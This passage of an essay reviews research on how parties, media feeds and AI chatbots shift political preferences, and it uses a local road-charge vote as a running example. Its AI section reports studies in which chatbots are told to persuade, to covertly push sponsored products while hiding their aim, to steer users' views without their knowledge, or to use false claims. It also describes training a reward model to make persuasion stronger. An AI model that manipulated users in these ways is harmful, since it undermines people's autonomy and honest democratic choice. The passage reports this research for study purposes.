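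Most experiments of this kind have to invent the party's position, but Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. Barber and Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2018) used this to separate loyalty to a party leader from ideology. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, the issues included abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage. One group learned of a liberal position Trump had taken, such as support for a minimum wage above $10 an hour, before giving its own opinion. Another group learned of a conservative position, and a control group gave its opinion without hearing about Trump.

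Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow Trump, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. If self-described conservatives had been applying conservative principles, a liberal statement from Trump should not have moved them to the left. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideology does.

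Still, when a question names a popular leader and mentions no argument or cost, people can answer to show their loyalty. Some respondents may only have wanted to agree with Trump and would not mind if the government left the minimum wage alone.

### When a real party reverses its position

When a party suddenly reverses its position on an issue, researchers can test its influence outside a survey experiment. People who supported the party before the reversal can't have chosen it for its new position. Researchers who interviewed them beforehand can see whether their views change with the party's, and can use other parties' supporters to estimate how much opinion would have changed anyway.

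*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), by the political scientists Slothuus and Bisgaard, uses a survey that questioned the same people five times around two policy reversals by Danish parties. The Danish Liberal Party and the Danish People's Party suddenly backed cutting unemployment benefits, and the Liberals also turned against an early retirement scheme they had previously defended. Their supporters' opinions changed immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their earlier views. Ahrens notes that supporters of other parties did not turn against unemployment benefits in the same way.

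The Speaker News Journal, a small news site, puts the shift at around 15%. Slothuus and Petersen had earlier analysed the same two reversals in *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders* and judged that the changes in opinion rivalled those in experiments. Both analyses concern the same events, so they count as one case. Separate evidence comes from Finland, where Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two structural reforms in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*. They found that voters' preferences shifted in response to welfare measures their own parties had introduced.

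These studies measure the combined effect of the reversal and everything that came with it. When a party changes its position, it gives reasons, its politicians go on television, and newspapers describe the problem it says it wants to solve. Its supporters may pay more attention to this than other people do. So the Danish shift can't all be attributed to the party's change of position alone, as it could be in an experiment that changed only a label. Parties also choose when to reverse, and are probably more willing to when they expect their supporters to accept it. The reversals that take place may therefore be more persuasive, on average, than those a party could attempt.

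For some decisions, only the combined effect matters. A government that wants to know whether its supporters approved of a cut before it announced the cut doesn't need to know whether the announcement or the arguments produced their approval.

### Letters, television and feeds

Researchers can also randomise the political messages people receive in ordinary life. In an experiment that Ahrens describes, Broockman and Butler (2017) worked with American legislators to randomly vary the policy positions in the legislators' official letters to constituents. Constituents tended to adopt their legislator's position, even when the letter gave little reason for it and they had previously disagreed. The setting is more realistic than a survey about an imaginary welfare policy, although an official letter from one's own representative probably gets more attention than most political messages.

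The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used a natural experiment in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) to measure how a television channel affects voting. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in about a fifth of American towns, and which towns received it was close to random. Across 9,256 towns, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

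That effect is small across a town but may be large among viewers, since most residents didn't watch. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured its audience. They assumed that, after they adjusted for other differences between towns, the companies' choices were unrelated to where Republicans were already gaining. Their method also measures votes, so it can't show which policy preferences changed, if any did.

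Researchers have run a randomized experiment on one news source, X (formerly Twitter). In 2023, its users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, in which X selected and ordered the posts and added some from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. Some users had to switch, and others kept the feed they already had.

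Among the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed, those told to switch to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions than those told to stay:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.
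- They were 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. These figures compare people by the feed they were assigned, and about 85% said they had mostly or always used it, so the effect on people who complied was probably slightly larger.

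Turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Users who left the algorithmic feed scored 0.02 standard deviations higher on the same index than users who stayed on it. This difference is too small to distinguish from zero, and a reversal would have lowered their scores. The comparison included about 3,700 people, which makes the estimate precise enough to rule out a drop as large as the rise from turning the algorithm on.

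The likely reason is that people changed which accounts they followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, so they would continue to see the activists' posts in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not switched.

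This may help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 American election, found no detectable effect on political attitudes. A study that only removes an influence can find no effect even if the influence changed people's attitudes long before. Similarly, a council can't recover what its residents thought before a campaign just by ending it, because they will keep the habits and sources they picked up from it.

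The difference could also have arisen because people who had chosen the chronological feed were already different from the other users. They were older and better educated, and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as wanting control over what they read. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the differences they could measure, but they acknowledge that unmeasured ones may remain. The effect also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. X can change its algorithm at any time, so the direction of the effect in 2023 is weak evidence of its direction now.

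### When the content of a policy still matters

Cohen's students appeared to ignore what a policy offered once they knew which party supported it. The political scientist John Bullock reached a more favourable view of voters in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). He told people about proposed changes to public health care and where party politicians stood on them, and varied both. The policy information affected people's attitudes at least as much as the party positions did, and hearing the party positions did not stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock stressed that people rarely have even a little such information in ordinary life.

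Ahrens cites the same experiments as evidence that people adapt to their party's position even when it conflicts with their ideology. The two readings are compatible, because a party's support can raise approval of a policy substantially while the policy's details raise or lower it just as much. A comparison that varies only the party's position can detect only the first effect.

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether loyalty to a leader makes people unreceptive to arguments against the leader's position. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), they presented 4,531 Americans with messages from a set of 48, which gave arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some people also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position influenced people, often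 more than the message did, but the messages were about as persuasive whether or not people learned that their leader disagreed.

Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points among people who don't know their leader's view, and the leader's opposition lowers it by 6 points among people who haven't seen the argument. If loyalty to the leader stopped the argument from having any effect, support would fall by 6 points among people who received both. If people weigh the two separately, it would fall by 2. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's results fit the second pattern. An opponent of the leader who sees support fall by 2 points might conclude that argument is useless, even though support would have fallen by 6 points without it.

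*Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) reports that Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people relied less on their party's position when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. This fits Cohen's observation that his students were already thinking. They lacked a reliable account of what the programme would do, so they reasoned from what their party's position suggested about it.

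People may also resist a party's position when the policy would hurt them. In *Party over Pocketbook*, an experiment on an issue with major personal consequences, Slothuus and Bisgaard found that party positions moved opinion at least as much as in previous studies, but did not lead people to go against their own interests. Both can be true if parties mostly move people who have little at stake or whose interests already fit the party's position. The average effect would then overstate how far a party moves the people who stand to lose most.

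### Holcombe's anchor and derivative preferences

Randall Holcombe, who argues that voters follow political elites, distinguishes two kinds of political preference. An anchor preference is the attachment around which a person organises their politics, usually to a party, a leader or an ideology, and sometimes to a single issue. Derivative preferences are the views a person adopts because they go with the anchor. For instance, somebody with no opinion on tariffs might join a party out of concern about abortion and then adopt its position on tariffs.

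In the chapter *Influences over Preference Formation* (2023), Holcombe argues that political preferences should be easier to influence than consumer preferences. Advertising and other people already influence what we buy, even though our choices determine what we get, while an individual's political choice has almost no effect on the outcome. He also notes that people resist this account of their own opinions but accept it more readily of others', a pattern Cohen also found.

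The Danish reversals are the best evidence for Holcombe's account. Supporters kept their party and changed their view of unemployment benefits, which is what we would expect if the party was the anchor and the policy view derived from it. Barber and Pope's results also fit, since many self-described conservatives took more liberal positions when Trump did. Their anchor appears to have been the leader or the party, rather than a commitment to conservative policies.

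The X experiment only partly fits Holcombe's account. Seven weeks with the algorithm changed people's policy views but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with, which is consistent with the idea that anchors are harder to move. But Holcombe's account is mainly about people who take their views from leaders on their own side, and here a change in what a website displayed was enough to change opinions. Some of the activists users began to follow may count as political elites, but the algorithm first brought them to users' attention.

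Experiments by Bullock and by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand count against a strong version of the theory, in which a policy view derives entirely from an anchor. If that were true, arguments about a policy would have no effect on people who already know where their party stands, but they do. Goren and Chapp's finding that views on culture-war issues produce party loyalty poses a different problem. Holcombe can reply that such issues are the anchors for some people. He may be right, but he would need to identify the anchor before any attitudes change, because if he gives that label afterwards to whichever attitude stayed stable, no result could prove him wrong.

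A weaker claim survives, which is that party attachment shapes many policy preferences, especially among people who know little about the policy and have little at stake. Information about the policy also shapes their preferences. Ahrens proposes that public opinion is an "elastic corridor" that limits how far parties can go. Parties can stretch it, but they lose voters if they repeatedly contradict what those voters care about most. This explains the Danish results without implying that the public simply adopts the parties' preferences. It leaves open whether following a party is a sensible way to delegate a hard question.

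### From an effect to a changed decision

A council needs to know what share of voters a 10-point effect applies to before it can tell whether the effect changed the result of a vote. If group *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of voters and the influence changes its support by *d*ᵢ points, overall support changes by the sum of *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ across all groups.

Suppose 48% of voters support the road charge. A party backed by 30% of voters then endorses it, and support among those voters rises by 10 points. Overall support rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, to 51%, and the charge passes. To bring overall support to 50%, the endorsement would have had to raise support among the party's voters by at least 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7 points. If overall support had started at 40%, the same endorsement would have raised it to 43%, and the charge would still have failed.

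The answer also depends on who heard the endorsement and how everybody else reacted:

| What happens after the endorsement | Calculation | Final support |
|---|---|---|
| All the party's supporters hear it and support among them rises by 10 points | 48 + 0.3 × 10 | 51% |
| Only 60% of them hear it, and the rest don't move | 48 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 | 49.8% |
| All of them hear it, but support falls by 5 points in a rival party of the same size | 48 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 | 49.5% |
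| All of them hear it and support among them rises by 15 points | 48 + 0.3 × 15 | 52.5% |

In a survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group hears the party's position, so researchers have to scale down the measured effect to account for people who would miss that position in real life. The Danish panel's estimate needs no such adjustment because the study followed people through actual events, when some of them presumably weren't paying attention. If the reported shift of around 15% means percentage points among a party's voters, a party with 30% of voters could move national opinion by about 4.5 points.

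The size of an effect also depends on what is being compared. Cohen's first experiment compared a party's support for a policy with its opposition to it, whereas Barber and Pope compared a leader's endorsement with silence. A change from opposition to support will usually move people further than a change from silence to support, so Cohen's comparison is likely to overstate how different people's preferences would have been if the party had said nothing.

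Results from an unusual group should not be generalised to an entire party. In Cohen's fourth experiment, 76% of the students who saw no party label wrote an editorial in favour of the job-training programme, compared with 29% of those who thought Democrats opposed it. If all supporters of a party with 30% of voters reacted like that, the party's opposition would reduce overall support for a policy by 14 percentage points. This is about three times the Danish estimate, and there is little reason to expect such a strong reaction outside a group of strongly liberal students.

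A vote depends on how many people switch sides, so estimating the impact on a vote requires converting an effect on an opinion scale into that number. If opinions follow a bell curve and about half the public supports a policy, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, like the one on X, moves roughly 5% of people from one side to the other. If 90% already support it, the same shift moves only about 2%, because fewer people are near the dividing point. If the people newly exposed to the algorithm are a tenth of all voters, even a 5% switch among them changes the overall result by only half a percentage point.

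Any of these calculations can be wrong if the effect changes before the vote. Cohen measured opinions within minutes, and the experiment on X lasted seven weeks. If a vote takes place six months after a party's endorsement, the council needs to know how much of the effect remains and whether the other side has campaigned since. Even without knowing this, it can work backwards from the result. If the charge passed with 51% and the endorsing party has 30% of voters, the endorsement was decisive only if it added at least 3.3 points to polling-day support among the party's own voters. That is well within the range of effects these studies report, so the council could not safely claim that the charge would have passed anyway.

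## Measuring how far AI systems shape preferences

Before she votes on the road charge, Carla may also talk to a chatbot, which could influence her in three ways. The first is deliberate persuasion. The car park owner could run a chatbot that texts residents and argues against the charge. The second is slanted help with another task. Carla could ask an assistant to help her write to the council, and its suggestions might all lean against the charge. The third is latent bias. She could ask an ordinary chatbot for a neutral summary of road charges and get one that favours a side, although nobody told the chatbot to favour it.

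Researchers know most about deliberate persuasion because it is the easiest to test. They can ask people for their opinions, randomly assign them to talk with a chatbot instructed to change them, and ask again afterwards. Slanted help and latent bias are by-products of other requests, so it is harder to predict when they will occur or which way they will shift people's opinions.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

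*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on deliberate persuasion with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with one of 19 language models. The statements covered 707 issues. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points towards its position, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A model told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points.

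These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a single 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The results gave only limited support to the common fears that ever larger models will become irresistibly persuasive and that chatbots will tailor their arguments to each person's weaknesses. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with only 1.6 more points of persuasion. Giving the models information about the participant added 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point.

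Training a model to persuade could make a larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. The method added much less to the effect of commercial models, but the car park owner wouldn't necessarily need a commercial model.

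In the same month, *Nature* published experiments by Lin and colleagues on how chatbots affect support for candidates. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes the American experiment, in which voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters just over 2 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

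About one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, cautioned that voting intentions are not votes. He also said about a third of the American effect remained after a month.

All these figures compare having a conversation with seeing no persuasion, but voters in a real campaign see plenty of advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) therefore compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, the models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

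### Whether the claims have to be true

The chatbots seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the *Science* study, styles of argument that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Techniques that psychologists might have expected to work better, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to persuade. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

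If a chatbot changed Carla's mind by giving her information, it probably changed her beliefs more than her values. A council might find this reassuring, because it can answer claims about traffic with evidence. But information can persuade without being accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made their models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

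In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against it.

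Costello and colleagues also found that corrections afterwards reversed the increase in belief, and that telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theory. That instruction would probably do less to restrain a chatbot in a dispute like the one over the road charge. Few true facts support a false conspiracy theory, but the car park owner could find a dozen against the charge and leave out everything in its favour.

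### Comparison with expert human persuaders

People have always tried to persuade one another, so it matters whether AI systems do it better than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win cash bonuses. They also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and members of the public who had done best in a persuasion tournament. The experimenters did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

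| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own results improved too little to rule out chance.

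The AI's lead appears to come from how fast it writes. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

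These contests took place in text, where fast writing is an advantage. Some of the debaters might have done better in a hall, and a canvasser might do better on a doorstep. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't show that a chatbot would have more influence over Carla than a friend would.

In a final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

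However, an effect on opinion is a poor guide to the effect on action. In another 2026 study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models urged people to sign one of eight real British petitions. The study reports sizeable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. They add that conversations packed with information, which change opinions most, are less effective at getting people to take political action.

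In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also become undetectable. The AI's remaining effect suggests that some opinions really changed, because people who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep the same answer for months. But since most of the effect faded, a campaign would gain more from conversations held in the week before a vote than from conversations held months earlier.

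### Slanted help and latent bias

People have less reason to push back against slanted help from an AI assistant than against open argument, because they think of the assistant as working for them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue, some with help from a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles. In the most covert version, the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing.

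After choosing, the shoppers could keep the book or exchange it for $1. The chatbot's promotion changed which books they chose but did not detectably change how often they kept the book. A retailer that treated these purchases as realised preferences would therefore find customers who bought sponsored books and were content with them, and it could not tell from its sales figures that the chatbot had steered them.

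In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, researchers tested the political equivalent, a writing assistant whose suggestions favour one side of an issue. Warning people about the bias did not help, which differs from most of the evidence on warnings about deliberate persuasion.

Latent bias is hard to measure because even an unbiased conversation can change opinions. If Carla asks for a summary and learns that a nearby town's charge cut traffic by a fifth, she has reason to view such a charge more favourably. Researchers have to show that the chatbot moved people further in one direction than a fair account would have. One place to look is chatbots' summaries of history, because a reader who asks what happened isn't expecting an argument. A 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* examined such summaries.

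*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from spoken conversations. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from −5 (something had not gone far enough) to 5 (it had gone too far). Compared with a control group, a model that argued "not far enough" moved their ratings by −0.96, and a model that argued "too far" moved them by 0.38. A model with no instruction to take a side still moved them by −0.37.

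The midpoint between the two persuasive models' shifts is (−0.96 + 0.38) ÷ 2, or −0.29, which is close to the undirected model's shift. This pattern would arise if the model had its own lean of about −0.3 and the instruction to persuade added or subtracted about 0.7. But it could also arise if the better evidence was on the "not far enough" side, or if the model tended to agree with participants who already leaned that way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need an independent standard for what a balanced conversation contains.

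Even a small latent bias could matter for a vote because it could reach everyone who uses the same system. It would then be another common cause limiting how reliable a majority can be.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments paid people to sit down and discuss an issue with a chatbot. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

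- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

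This is the strongest evidence so far that large effects in the laboratory need not carry over to everyday use. The open conversation worked about as well as expected from earlier experiments, so the participants were not unusually hard to persuade. Yet the covert version had very little effect over eight weeks.

An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that the policy came up for everybody and the chatbot moved each of them by that amount, in which case covert persuasion is weak. But the average would be the same if the policy came up for only one participant in ten and the chatbot moved that person by 0.34 standard deviations. Covert persuasion would then be powerful but rare, and it would have much more effect on a subject that people bring up often, such as their health or an election in its last week.

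The estimate is also somewhat uncertain. If the three groups were of equal size and the analysis didn't use people's earlier opinions, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be about ±0.085 standard deviations. Covert persuasion might then have had no effect, or an effect of up to about 0.12 standard deviations. Using earlier opinions would narrow that range. Even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of one open conversation, so the contrast between covert persuasion and open conversation doesn't depend on the exact figure.

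An effect of 0.12 would still equal the one researchers found when they moved X users onto its algorithmic feed for seven weeks. The feed may have had a clear effect because it shows users political posts whether or not they asked for them. If a chatbot kept raising economic policy while someone was planning a holiday, the attempt to influence them would be obvious.

The experiment tested one policy for eight weeks, so it can't rule out that an assistant could gradually change a person's outlook over several years by leaning the same way on many subjects. It also doesn't cover people who ask a chatbot how they should vote. The laboratory results may be a better guide for them, because they have chosen to have the conversation.

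### Reach and willingness to engage

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion measures how attitudes change when researchers enforce exposure. A campaign can't force people to talk to a chatbot, and even a persuasive chatbot has no effect on people who never talk to it.

Some American campaigns now use AI systems to text voters. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says the firm sent over 3 million messages before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or a little over one for every 100 messages. If one in 25 of those people changed their voting intention, as in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the 3 million messages would have changed about 1,400 intentions.

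If the firm made its chatbot twice as persuasive, the figure would rise to 2,800. If it instead got five people in 100 to reply, the figure would rise to 6,000 without any improvement in the chatbot. Both figures are probably too high, because people who reply to a campaign may already support it, and the effect will fade before polling day unless the conversation takes place shortly before it.

Reach also limits how much money a campaign can save by using AI, because the campaign still has to pay to get people's attention even if the AI's messages cost almost nothing. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

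Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the success of AI persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. The US midterms are consistent with this. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, but the Democrats won comfortably. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from within their own circles.

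An election result is an imprecise measure of persuasion, though. The advertisements were videos and pictures rather than conversations, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. A chatbot that moved opinion by one percentage point could have decided a close race, but nobody could have detected its effect in a landslide.

Campaigns also have to find people willing to listen, whereas the companies that run popular chatbots already have hundreds of millions of people talking to their products every week. Some of those people talk about politics, though most conversations are about something else. Evidence that voters ignore campaign texts is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot company could do, and Kalla's experiment is more relevant.

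### Labels and warnings

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring disclosure. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice in the week before the requirement took effect.

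In one experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Those given no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those shown a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated moved 13.1 points. Another group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. That group moved only 6.3 points.

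The label failed even though almost everybody noticed it. In all three groups, 98% or 99% of people said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a similar result for written messages, from an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policy. Support rose by nearly 10 points whether the arguments were labelled as written by an AI system, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled, although over 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

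Labeling a message as AI-written may even make some people more receptive to it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to the opposing side when they thought its message came from AI rather than a person. If Carla expects a human opponent to be hostile or self-interested, learning that she is talking to a machine could make her less defensive.

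Warnings about persuasion have worked better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

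Both successful notices told people something about the chatbot's purpose, which is most likely why they worked and the label did not. Carla already knows that a chatbot is a machine, but she may not have considered that someone could have instructed it to change her vote.

#### Why some warnings fail

*Just the Facts* (2026) is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In that study, an AI system argued people out of conspiracy beliefs in conversation. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, and belief still fell by 9.1 points.

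The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The effect was an estimated 1.8 points weaker than that of the standard conversation, but plausible values ranged from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger. The standard conversation seems to have reduced belief by about 11 points, so the results don't quite rule out the halving that other researchers found, though the study's own statistical test favours no difference.

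The effect of a warning may also depend on the subject. Someone who believes a false theory can hear evidence that she has no good answer to, and that evidence is just as strong when she knows why the AI is presenting it. Political questions usually have respectable arguments on both sides, and a warning can remind people that they have heard only one side. Orchinik and Rand say that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

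Even a person who takes the warning about the biased writing assistants seriously may not know how to act on it. The assistant offers a sentence as help with her own letter rather than as an argument she could reject, and if she accepts it, she has, in a small way, argued for the position herself. A general warning doesn't tell her which suggestions she would have written anyway.

Successful warnings can also do harm by making people resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers instructed ChatGPT to try to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, without deceiving anyone. Suggesting to people that the model was politically biased made it less persuasive. If the council used a chatbot to explain well-founded traffic forecasts, a rival could make the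 chatbot less persuasive by calling it biased.

So halving persuasion makes people's preferences better if the chatbot was misleading them and worse if it was right. Orchinik and Rand call for further work on how to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. This would require testing the same warning on accurate and inaccurate chatbots.

A notice about purpose also depends on honest reporting. The car park owner could describe his chatbot as a neutral guide to local transport, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. With latent bias, there is no purpose to report. The developer may not know which way its chatbot leans any more than Carla does, so it would have to measure the bias before it could disclose it.

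## Judging which influences count against a preference

A council may know that a party or a chatbot moved its residents by ten points and still not know whether to hold that against their answers. It can't object merely that something caused their preferences. As the philosopher John Christman wrote in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), "no person is self-made". Philosophers and lawmakers have therefore proposed tests to separate the causes that discredit a preference from those that don't. Three residents of the town with the road charge will help to compare them:

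- Ewa works at the bus depot. She wanted to be a driver until she learned that the manager never promotes women to driving. She now says that driving is dull, and when the council asks staff whether to open driver training to women, she answers that she isn't interested.
- Bilal supported the road charge until the leader of his party came out against it. He now opposes it too.
- Carla turned against the charge after a chatbot gave her twelve pieces of evidence, four of which were false.

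### How the want arose

The social theorist Jon Elster asked in *Sour Grapes* (1983) why social choice should aim to satisfy wants if "a process that preempts the choice" may have shaped them. His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would say that nobody loses anything if the fox goes without. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour because he expects to be excluded from them, so his preferences can hardly justify excluding him. Elster called wants formed in this way adaptive preferences. He also objected that if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and the utilitarian could not say which to choose.

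By this reasoning, the depot manager can't defend his rule by saying that Ewa doesn't want to drive. But Elster approved of character planning, in which a person knows that an option is closed and deliberately learns to value what she can have.

It is hard to say exactly what separates adaptive preferences from character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's text and rejects them all. The first is that adaptive preferences are suspect because they are the product of causes, but character planning has causes too. The second is that they are suspect because they form unconsciously, but so do hunger and the desire for sleep, which are not suspect. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas meta-preferences, or wants about one's own wants, guide character planning. But meta-preferences can also work unconsciously and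 can come from an oppressive upbringing.

Colburn argues that adaptive preferences result from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he admits that he believes it because they are out of reach. But someone who has learned to enjoy blackberries because the grapes are out of reach can admit this and enjoy the blackberries just as much.

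Ewa might be in either position. If she could say "I gave up on driving because they won't let me" and stay content, she has planned her character. If that thought would make her stop believing that driving is dull, her preference is adaptive. She gives the same answer in both cases, so the council can't tell from its survey which one applies.

Elster's account of adaptive preferences doesn't cover Bilal or Carla, because neither lost an option. Colburn's idea of covert influence might apply to Bilal if he thinks he judged the charge on its merits and would change his mind on learning that he hadn't. Cohen's students likewise thought they had judged welfare policies on their merits. Carla knows that the chatbot's evidence persuaded her, but she doesn't know that some of it is false. Whether the influence on her was covert depends on whether that falsity is part of the explanation for her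 preference.

### What the want accommodates

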